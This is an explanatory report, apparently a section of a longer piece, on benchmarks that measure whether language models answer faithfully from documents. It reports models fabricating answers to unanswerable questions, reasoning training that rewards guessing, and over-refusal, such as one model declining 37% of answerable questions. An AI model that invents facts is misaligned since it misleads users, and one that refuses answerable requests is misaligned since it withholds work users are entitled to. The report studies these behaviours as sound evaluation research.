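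In an older test, the company Galileo had models find particular information in a document, so the answers could stay short however long the document was. *Models Ranked for Hallucinations* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97 out of 1 on short documents and 1.0 on medium and long ones, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.94 on short, 1.0 on medium and 0.92 on long documents. These scores fit the idea that longer summaries, rather than longer documents, cause some of the rise on Vectara's leaderboard. The evidence is weak because GPT-4o graded the answers and could have missed errors, and because performance did fall at much greater lengths in the ATLAS tests.

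FACTS Grounding provides little evidence on how document length affects grounding. Its average document is short, and Cheng and colleagues publish one overall grounding score per model rather than scores by length. They acknowledge that a more detailed analysis of what makes questions hard would be useful.

### Repeated and reworded questions

A single pass rate doesn't show whether a model would answer the same question equally well a second time. Suppose two models each score 90% on a benchmark that asks each question once. The first answers nine in ten questions faithfully every time and always fails the rest. The second has a 90% chance of answering any question faithfully each time. If a user asked each question five times, the first model would give five faithful answers for 90% of the questions, and the second for only about 59%.

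Averages over many questions vary less than single answers because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. Roig's two runs of the same model on separate servers, for example, differed by 2.4 points. Jacovi and colleagues split the FACTS Grounding prompts into similar public and private halves and published the first results for both. Averaged over the three judges and before disqualifications, eight of the nine models had scores on the two halves within 2.5 points of each other. The ninth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored about 78% on the public half and 72% on the private one. A model's score can therefore change by several points on a new set of similar questions, even when each set has more than 850.

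FACTS Grounding has one wording for each request, and Vectara uses one prompt for every article, so neither leaderboard measures how often a model's answer changes when the same question about the same document is reworded. For example, a user who asks "What were the side effects?" instead of "Were there any side effects?" may get a different answer.

Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven sets of instructions on the same answers, 87% of which people had rated as grounded. Judging from the published error rates, GPT-4o would have passed more than 98% of the answers with one set, about 75% with another, and only about 55% with a third, which made it check each sentence and then confirm its verdict. A judge compares an answer with a document, and a model has to make a similar comparison when a user asks "Does this contract allow subletting?"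 Wording therefore probably has some effect there too, though it could be much smaller for a simple question than for a long set of grading instructions.

### Applying an average to one paper

The chance that an answer is faithful depends on the document and the request, so a score of 70% on FACTS Grounding doesn't mean that each answer has a 70% chance of being faithful. Suppose that a model hallucinates in 4% of its summaries of simple articles and 16% of its summaries of complex ones. Its overall rate on Vectara's mix of articles would be about 10%, but a reader with a dense technical paper should expect a rate nearer to 16%.

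Research papers also differ from most of the material in FACTS Grounding. Its prompts don't require expert knowledge or mathematics, while a question about a paper often requires both, for example to tell whether a reported difference is statistically significant. A typical paper is several times longer than the average FACTS document. The researchers also removed scanned files they considered unreadable. Many people work with such files routinely, and the scores don't measure how a model would handle them.

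The pass rates also don't show how serious the errors are, since an answer with one harmless addition fails FACTS Grounding just like an answer that reverses a trial's main result.

Both benchmarks also put the whole document in the prompt, so their scores don't include errors caused by retrieval. Even when a commercial tool supplies the full text, its instructions to the model may differ from the strict ones in these tests.

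The largest gap in both tests is questions that the document can't answer. The FACTS prompts had to be requests that the document could address, and in Vectara's test models only summarise articles. A model could therefore lead both tables and still invent a dose when a user asks for one that the paper doesn't give.

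## Experiments with questions the document cannot answer

To measure how often a model invents an answer, researchers need questions that a document does not answer. They can have people write such questions, delete the passage that contains the answer, ask about something that does not exist, or damage the text until it no longer answers the question. With any of these methods, some questions may still be answerable, and others may be so obviously unanswerable that they test very little.

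### Questions written by people

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had online workers write 53,775 questions that short Wikipedia paragraphs do not answer. The collection is called SQuAD 2.0. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and a careless reader will pick the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The plausible answers misled people as well as programs, and about half of all wrong answers to the unanswerable questions matched them exactly.

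Unanswerable questions were much easier to spot when simple software made them than when people wrote them. The best program of the time had an F1 score (based on word overlap) of 67.6 on the human-written set. It scored 83.0 when software had paired questions with the wrong paragraph of the same article, and 89.6 when software had swapped names, numbers or adjectives in answerable questions.

People also mislabel questions. When Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 questions labeled unanswerable, seven had an answer in the paragraph. A perfect reader would answer those seven and appear to fabricate 7% of the time, so a set with this many errors can't measure the low fabrication rates of the best current models.

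The writers of SQuAD 2.0 questions could see the paragraph and set out to mislead, whereas real users usually ask because they haven't read the document. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) describes QASPER, a dataset that imitates real use with 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. Specialists wrote the questions after reading only the title and abstract, and other specialists looked for the answers in the full text. Some questions had no answer because the paper didn't cover the point. QASPER is closer to ordinary use, but its method produces few unanswerable questions. According to *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (2022), only 810 of its 7,993 answers are marked unanswerable. Each of those labels is also reliable only if the person who searched the paper missed nothing.

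Collections also differ in which questions they count as unanswerable. *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (2024) treats the answer "maybe" in PubmedQA, a set of biomedical questions, as unanswerable, although the text addresses the question but is inconclusive. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorted 800 unanswerable questions in six languages and found that some were too vague to answer and others rested on a false premise. If a user asks why all the participants left the insomnia trial, for example, the best reply is that only two did, but a grader that accepts only "the document does not say" would mark that reply wrong.

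### Deleting or damaging the evidence

Deleting the answer from the document lets researchers test the same question with and without the evidence. For *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 questions in Japanese about invented companies, products and people, and gave each question at least eight passages. To make a question unanswerable, they removed the passages with the evidence and left the others, which contain similar keywords but no answer. Because the subjects are invented, a model can't have learned the answer in training.

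Deleting the sentence that answers a question doesn't make the question unanswerable if the rest of the document still implies the answer. Suppose a longer version of the insomnia report also has a table showing that the control group slept 6 hours 10 minutes and the treatment group 6 hours 44 minutes. Without the sentence about the 34-minute difference, a reader can still calculate it from the table.

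*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) found the same problem when it tested three recent models on 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must translate new ones. In one version of each puzzle, software deleted the example that the most questions seemed to depend on, such as the only sentence containing the Pali word *hoti* ("is"). In another, it deleted an example at random. The models had instructions to reply "N/A" if they lacked the information. Out of 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on 2, Gemini 3 Flash on 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30. Each model's count fell to 0, 2 and 21 respectively after excluding puzzles on which it had also abstained before the deletion.

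Many of the answers were right, so they are weaker evidence of fabrication than they first appear. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as high on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On the Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90. It may have remembered the published puzzles or worked out the missing words from related forms. The software treated each whole word as a unit, so it would miss a word that a solver could build from a stem and an ending in other examples. Most questions in a puzzle also didn't depend on the deleted example. The explanation matters in a document test because an answer is faithful if the model worked it out from the remaining text, but not if the model recalled it from training.

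Asking about something that doesn't exist avoids this difficulty, since no document can imply the salary of an employee the researcher made up. But the question may become too easy, because a model may only need to notice that the name isn't in the text.

Researchers can also leave the answer in place and damage the text around it. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses 176 kinds of damage. One makes a report give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. Another pairs a question about a city's average income with a text that gives only two people's salaries. It is hard to decide what a good reply would be in these cases. Many users would be happy with an answer that reported both revenue figures and pointed out the conflict, but a test that expects a refusal may count it as wrong.

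### Fabrication and over-refusal

An evaluator can set the fabrication rate beside an *over-refusal rate*, the share of answerable questions that get a no-answer response.

The table shows results for four made-up models on a test with 60 answerable and 40 unanswerable questions. Accuracy is the share of all 100 questions handled correctly, so a no-answer response to an unanswerable question counts as correct.

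| Model | Answerable (right / wrong / declined) | Unanswerable (declined / fabricated) | Fabrication rate | Over-refusal rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 0 / 0 / 60 | 40 / 0 | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Never declines | 54 / 6 / 0 | 0 / 40 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Cautious | 48 / 2 / 10 | 36 / 4 | 10% | 17% | 84% |
| Bold | 56 / 2 / 2 | 28 / 12 | 30% | 3% | 84% |

The first two models each have one error rate of zero but are useless for answering questions about a document. Measuring accuracy reveals this problem, but it doesn't distinguish the cautious model from the bold one, even though the bold model invents three times as many answers.

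Accuracy also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If it were 10%, about the share in QASPER, the bold model would score 91% and the cautious one 81%. If it were half, as in the SQuAD 2.0 test set, the cautious model would score 85% and the bold one 82%. A model that always declined would score about 50% on SQuAD 2.0, and Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the programs of 2018 scored closer to that than to human performance.

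The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions also affects how far a user can trust a no-answer response. Suppose people ask the cautious model 1,000 questions, of which 100 are unanswerable. It correctly declines 90 of those but also declines 150 of the other 900. So 150 of its 240 no-answer responses, more than 60%, are wrong, despite its low fabrication rate. The bold model would be wrong in 30% of such responses.

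### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a refusal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that declining is then never the best choice. A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and zero if it declines, so even a wild guess is worthwhile. OpenAI's plain-language account of the same title gives the example of a model with no information about someone's birthday. Guessing "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

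Giving credit for correct refusals only partly solves the problem. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to its answer being right, 25% to the document containing no answer, and 45% to the document containing a different one. Under the accuracy measure in the table above, answering earns 0.30 points on average and declining earns 0.25, so by these estimates the model scores higher by answering, despite a 70% chance of being wrong.

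Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and setting the marks so that a model gains by answering only if its confidence is above t:

- right answer: 1 point
- "I don't know": 0 points
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t) points

The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. At a threshold of 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper prints 2 as the penalty for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

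Applied to the four made-up models, the rule produces these totals:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Always declines | Never declines | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 48 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | −84 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | −360 | −6 | −70 |

The bold model scores higher if errors carry no penalty, the two models tie at a threshold of 0.5, and the cautious model scores higher at 0.75. At 0.9, a user would do better with a model that always declined than with either. The threshold therefore has to reflect how much harm a wrong answer would do, which differs between a drug dose and the name of a song.

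Kalai and colleagues accept that no single threshold suits every use. They want the test's instructions to state the threshold so that a model can adjust, just as students are told in some school exams that wrong answers lose marks. They also want the rule added to existing, popular benchmarks. Nine of the ten they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". If developers build models to do well on those nine, a separate hallucination test will have little influence.

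The rule can change a model's behaviour only if the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be correct. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models how confident they were, more than 73% of replies came with the highest possible confidence, although only 40% to 69% were correct. A model that responds this way would answer nearly every question, whatever the threshold.

Training may help models decline when they should. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models with 1 for success, c for declining and 0 for an error. Subtracting c from each reward and dividing by 1 − c gives 1, 0 and −c/(1 − c), so this is the same rule with t = c. Standard training methods worked badly with these rewards, and in a maze game they often produced a program that always took the safe option. A modified method cut the error rate on competition mathematics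 from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 points, so the model must have declined at least 73% of the problems. Arora and colleagues didn't test questions about documents, where the model also has to judge whether the text contains an answer.

### A large test with invented documents

Roig's study from March 2026 is the largest of these experiments. Its method, called RIKER, starts with a database of invented people, things and facts. Software fills in templates to turn the database into readable documents without using a language model, and generates questions from the same records. Because the database contains the right answers, a program can grade each reply, which avoids the errors of human markers and language models used as judges.

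Some questions ask for a fact from one document, and others require combining facts from several. Roig reports a single fabrication rate for unanswerable questions about unknown names and those about missing details, so the results don't show which kind is harder.

The study tested 35 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Each model ran eight times at each of four settings, on whichever collections of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens it could accept. In total, the models processed and wrote 172 billion tokens. The table shows results for eight of the models, using each model's best setting for each measure.

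| Model | Facts found, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication rate, 32,000 | Fabrication rate, 128,000 | Fabrication rate, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 12.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% | 30.6% | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
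| Llama 4 Scout | 84.2% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the unanswerable questions, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. No model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but only two of those seven, Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6, were tested at that length, so there is little evidence of how the other five would perform on very long documents.

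Those two models had the same fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens, but at 200,000 tokens one had a rate of 10% and the other 70%. Someone choosing between them from the 32,000-token test alone could not have predicted this difference.

Llama 3.1 70B is an extreme case of a model that finds facts well but also invents them. At the setting that gave its best overall accuracy, it found 90% of the facts but fabricated answers to 53% of the unanswerable questions. Even at its best setting for avoiding fabrication, it fabricated answers to 49.5% of them. A test with only answerable questions would give it about the same score as GLM 4.5 Air, which fabricated answers to 3.4% of the unanswerable ones.

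Larger models weren't reliably better. Llama 3.1's fabrication rate was 40% with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion. Roig suggests that training matters more than size, since the GLM models did well at 32,000 tokens and the Llama 3 models did badly at every size. The study didn't compare training methods, so this is a guess.

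A falling fabrication rate doesn't always mean that a model is answering well, either. The rate for Llama 3.2 1B, the weakest model in the test, dropped from 47% to 28% when the collection grew to 128,000 tokens, but its overall accuracy was only 29%.

#### Temperature

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, and people often recommend this for factual work. Roig compared zero with 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. Zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations, but one of the higher temperatures gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53%. Roig concludes that zero can increase fabrication for most models.

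The figures don't support that conclusion. Three of the four temperature settings were above zero, so if temperature made no difference, one of those three would come out best about 75% of the time. One of them did so only 53% of the time, so zero was best more often than chance would predict. The differences were also usually small. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between the best and worst temperatures was about 2 points, compared with more than 70 points between the best and worst models.

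A temperature of zero did have a clear disadvantage with long inputs, because models were more likely to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of replies at a temperature of zero and 2% at 1.0. At 200,000 tokens, the rates for GLM 4.7 were 2.6% and 0.05%.

#### Limits of the study

RIKER avoids many of the usual problems with grading, but its template-generated documents are more regular than real contracts and papers. The study was in English and left out the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that many people use. Roig, its only author, works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor, and other researchers have not yet repeated the work with a different method. RIKER's exact rates may not apply to a user's own files. The large gaps between models with similar fact-finding scores are more convincing, because all the models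 answered the same kinds of questions and the same program graded their answers.

### Damaged passages

The questions in RIKER are unanswerable because information is missing. RefusalBench covers six kinds of flaw: missing information, contradictions, ambiguity, false premises, questions that need more or less detail than the text gives, and requests for an opinion when the text has only facts. Muhamed and colleagues began with questions that leading models had answered correctly from the original text, so they could attribute later failures to the flaws. Several language models rewrote the questions and passages to introduce these flaws at three levels of severity. An item entered the test only if all these models approved it. A human expert checked 180 items from each of the two resulting sets and approved 93% of the single-passage items and 88% of the multi-document items.

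At the lowest of the three severity levels, a competent model should still be able to answer. At the other two, it should refuse and choose the code that gives the correct reason for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy on single passages, at 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%.

Models can score badly on refusal accuracy without fabricating answers, because they must also give the expected reason for refusing. A model that declines because "information is missing" fails if the expected reason is that the question is ambiguous, although its refusal would serve a user nearly as well. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but gave the right reason for just 54.1% of its refusals. Models also handled missing information better than any other flaw, while almost none could recognise a mismatch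 in the level of detail. Refusal accuracy therefore understates how well models handle a question about missing information, such as a dose that the paper doesn't give.

GPT-4o had a low rate of missed refusals, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Those questions were all written to have a slight flaw, so it would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary ones. Across models, those that refused more answerable questions tended to miss fewer necessary refusals (a correlation of −0.78).

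Models did even worse on *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the source of the set with several documents. People judged which of its retrieved passages were relevant, and when none were, models declined to answer at most 31% of the time. The passages came from real searches of the web and private files, so they often resemble what a retrieval system would supply.

### Does training in reasoning make models guess more?

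*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 collections, including SQuAD 2.0 and QASPER, into a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Only some of the questions come with a document. Others have no known answer, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight.

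The test covered twenty models, and a small judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one collection to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with details missing. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average.

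Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were trained from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, where such training usually improves performance. They often made up the missing part of a problem and then solved it. Sometimes they expressed doubt while working through a problem but still gave a definite final answer.

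One possible cause is that this kind of training rewards only correct final answers, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. Abstention also got worse in another family of models, Tülu 3, after a training stage of this kind. But on questions with missing context, abstention dropped most sharply at an earlier stage, when the models learned to follow instructions from examples. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those examples included few questions with missing information.

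Other results suggest that the effect depends on the model. In RefusalBench, allowing Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning changed its refusal accuracy by less than one point, although this varied only how long one model reasoned, not its training. Itai and colleagues tested ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3 235B on 60 questions in each of two languages. The reasoning version was slightly better at declining, scoring 91.7% against 90.0% in English and 90.0% against 86.7% in Japanese, which are differences of one question and two. The 24% drop is good evidence that reasoning training can make models guess more, but it comes from two pairs of models that are now old, so it may not hold for every reasoning model.

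### The cost of caution

Itai and colleagues measured both kinds of error on closely matched questions. In the table, "correctly declined" covers 60 English questions, 54 with the evidence removed and six with contradictory or incomplete passages. "Over-refused" covers the original 54 with the evidence present. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

| Model | Correctly declined | Over-refused |
|---|---|---|
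| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.7% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 9.3% |
| o3 | 83.3% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 81.7% | 1.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 correctly declined the most unanswerable questions but also wrongly refused the most answerable ones, 20 of 54. GPT-5 correctly declined only two fewer and wrongly refused 5, so a model can avoid most fabrication without refusing a third of the questions it could answer. Surprisingly, Claude wrongly refused only 8 of the same 54 questions in the original Japanese.

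Users can also ask for caution in the prompt. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested the effect of ending the instructions with "Don't make it up." They inserted invented facts about the characters into text from Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and gave each model quizzes of 30 questions. Some questions asked for an inserted fact, some required an inference from the facts, and some asked for information that wasn't there. The standard prompt told models to give the most logical answer that followed from the text. The stricter prompt also told them to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was absent, and not to assume or infer anything beyond the text.

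The table shows the percentage of correct replies with the standard prompt and then with the stricter one. Except in the second row, each figure is an average over ten text lengths and ten positions of the inserted facts.

| Model | Inserted facts | Inferences | Absent information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, longest text only | 89.0 → 72.0 | 88.0 → 68.0 | 73.0 → 90.0 |
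| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |

On average, the warning did more good than harm for GPT-5 mini, since it prevented more fabrications than correct answers. On the longest texts, of 272,000 tokens, it did more harm than good. The model's score rose 17 points on absent information but fell 17 on facts and 20 on inferences, because it often replied that information was not mentioned when it was. In one quiz with the facts clustered near the middle, it scored 100% on absent information and zero on everything else. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking".

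The standard prompt probably makes the warning look more effective than it would be in practice. It gave the models no explicit way to decline, so some of the improvement may come from the permission to reply "Not mentioned" rather than from the instruction not to make things up. Testing a prompt that gives only this permission would separate the two effects.

The large loss on facts also appeared in only one of the four models. The warning barely affected Gemini or Claude, and DeepSeek gained 4.5 points on absent information and lost less than one point on facts. In AbstentionBench, a prompt describing when to abstain also made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, with no large rise in the share of abstentions that were mistaken.

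## Experiments that separate the document from what the model already knows

When a model correctly answers a question about a published paper, the answer may come from the paper in the prompt or from the model's training. If the insomnia trial were real and well known, a model could reply "34 minutes" without using the report. The reply would be faithful, but it wouldn't show how the model would handle a new contract or an unpublished draft.

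Training data includes some research papers. Most companies don't release their training data, but the makers of the open model OLMo 2 do, and *Test of Time* (2025) selected 40 research papers from that data. The study then used a method that estimates which training documents most influenced an answer. The method ranked the right paper in the top three of 10,000 documents for every fill-in-the-blank question, but for only 25% of the questions that a language model had written about the same papers. Rewording a question therefore seems to make a memorised paper's influence harder to trace, though the paper may still have helped the model answer.

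*RPC-Bench* (2026), a test on research papers, acknowledges that models may remember the papers from training. It argues that memory can't be the main reason for its scores, because newer models would then always beat older ones, and they don't. This is weak evidence, since newer models differ in many other ways. Its final test uses only papers from 2024, which helps with older models but not with those trained since.

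Researchers can use four controls to find out where answers come from:

| Control | What the tester does | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| No document | Asks the question alone | Questions the model can answer from memory or by guessing |
| Changed fact | Changes 34 minutes to 52 throughout the report and asks again | Whether the answer depends on that fact in the document |
| Invented entities | Replaces real names with made-up ones | How well the model reads when memory can't help |
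| Empty document | Uploads a blank page as the only source | How often a whole tool answers from outside its sources |

### Asking without the document

*SciDQA* (2024) asks each question about a scientific paper in three ways: with no paper, with only the title and abstract, and with the full text. The middle condition matters because an abstract often contains the main result, so a model may answer correctly without using the rest of the paper.

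Other researchers use this control to remove questions. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of long case files, three models tried all 1,604 questions without the files, and the researchers flagged any question that at least two models answered correctly. Such a filter becomes outdated as models improve. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuSiQue, a set of questions designed in 2021 so that models could not answer them without the text. Llama 3.3 70B has since scored above 26% F1 on it with no documents.

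The control shows which questions a model can answer from memory, but not whether it answers them from memory when given the document.

### Changing a fact in the document

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested this by swapping names in passages. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. Their software changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and measured a *memorization ratio*:

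M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions that still get the original answer, and p_s is the share that get the substitute. If 20 of 100 answers are the original, 60 are the substitute and 20 are something else, M is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. The formula ignores the last 20, although they also show that the change disrupted the model.

The models, small by today's standards, returned the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on questions from Google searches, and up to 75% after training on questions about news. Larger versions did so more often. Training on passages with swapped names almost eliminated the problem. The amount of evidence also mattered. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that a model trained to read many passages at once had memorization ratios below 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another.

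A low ratio can be misleading. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a model can easily follow the changed passage if it never knew the original answer, because it has nothing to revert to. Testers therefore also need to ask the question without the document. Swapping names can also make a passage read oddly. Human graders found that the new name fitted grammatically in 84% of Longpre and colleagues' passages, compared with 98% for the originals.

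### FaithEval

FaithEval avoids some of this awkwardness by having a language model rewrite or invent whole passages. Ming and colleagues used GPT-4o to build about 4,900 problems of three types:

- *Unanswerable* (2,400 problems). GPT-4o went through passages from ten existing question sets and removed or replaced the sentences that gave the answer.
- *Inconsistent* (1,500). GPT-4o wrote a version of each passage with false evidence for a different answer, and the researchers joined it to the original. In one problem, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in the other.
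- *Counterfactual* (1,000). The researchers took school science questions, picked a wrong option at random and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of false evidence for it, with unrelated paragraphs as distractions. The passage about magnetic wood is one of these.

A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then checked whether each passage supported the intended answer and no other. Three online workers also judged the unanswerable and inconsistent problems by majority vote, and they agreed more than 98% of the time on the unanswerable ones. The check on the counterfactual passages was weaker, since software only looked for the words of the intended answer. Only 68.9% contained the answer as a whole phrase, but most models showed the same pattern on that subset. People answered 95% of a sample of these questions correctly from the passages, so most seem clear enough.

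The prompt told all 18 models to use only the passage. For the first two types, it also told them to reply "unknown" or "conflict" where appropriate. The table gives the percentage of correct replies for seven models, accepting only those exact words for the first two types. The counterfactual scores come from a list in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025).

| Model | Unanswerable | Inconsistent | Counterfactual |
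|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 94.4 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 93.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.8 | 85.5 | 41.2 |
| Command R+ | 39.6 | 51.1 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 37.2 | 68.5 |
| Phi-3 mini | 6.3 | 2.6 | 75.7 |

Phi-3 mini, a very small model, had the best counterfactual score of all 18 models and came last on the other two types. A model that follows whatever the passage contains will do well when the passage is false, but badly when it must detect missing or contradictory information. GPT-4o was good at detecting contradictions between documents but often did not follow a false passage. An average of the three scores would hide these differences.

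GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original science questions correctly in the control without a document, which helps explain its result. It nearly always had a strong competing answer, and that answer was among the options. *Copy-Paste* suggests that larger models may rely more on their own knowledge. The Llama scores fit this, but the two Gemma 2 models tied at 55.7%, and Command R+ scored higher than the smaller Command R.

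On the unanswerable problems, every model scored at least 13.6 points lower than on the original passages. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, but the best score was only 71.8%. Many of the questions are about the real world, and Ming and colleagues didn't also ask them without a passage, so the results don't show whether a wrong reply was a guess or a fact recalled from training.

Adding the warning about conflicts to prompts with ordinary passages lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

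### Do newer models follow the document?

The models in FaithEval date from 2024 or earlier. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each document was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer with no document, and how often it gave the document's false answer in three conditions.

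| Model | Right with no document | False sentence alone | After first giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The last column covers only 100 of the questions. When told to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer to those questions nearly every time, so the wording of the request made far more difference than the choice of model.

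Models were also less likely to accept a document that contradicted their answer if they had already answered from memory, especially about well-known subjects. After answering from memory, Claude adopted 95.3% of the false answers about the most obscure third of subjects but 71.7% of those about the best known. Asking a question before attaching the document may therefore produce a less faithful answer than attaching it at the start.

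These results are encouraging, but the test was easy. One short sentence is hard to overlook, and for many of the questions the models had no correct answer in memory that conflicted with it. Missing knowledge can't fully explain the results, though, because Claude and GPT-5.5 also followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time on the best-known subjects when it appeared alone.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found a much larger effect with longer passages. The researchers first recorded each model's answer without a passage, then gave it a passage that agreed with that answer, a plausible one that disagreed, or an absurd one. In one absurd passage, a witch's dance party for tiny aliens carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. The models had to explain their reasoning and choose among four options, using only the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages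 than with passages that agreed with its original answer. When models only had to copy out the sentence containing the answer, the conflict made little difference.

The two studies may differ for several reasons, including how absurd the passages are and whether the real-world answer is among the options. Real papers rarely contain anything as strange as the dance party, so the 31-point drop probably overstates the risk for ordinary users. Still, the drop shows that even a fairly recent model doesn't always follow an instruction to use only the document.

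Newer models may have more trouble with documents that lack the answer than with documents that give a false one. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on FaithEval's unanswerable problems. It declined to answer only 5.1% of them with a plain prompt and 38.7% with a prompt about when to abstain. Their prompts differed from those of Ming and colleagues, so we can't conclude from these figures that GPT-5.1 is worse than GPT-4o.

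### Using invented entities

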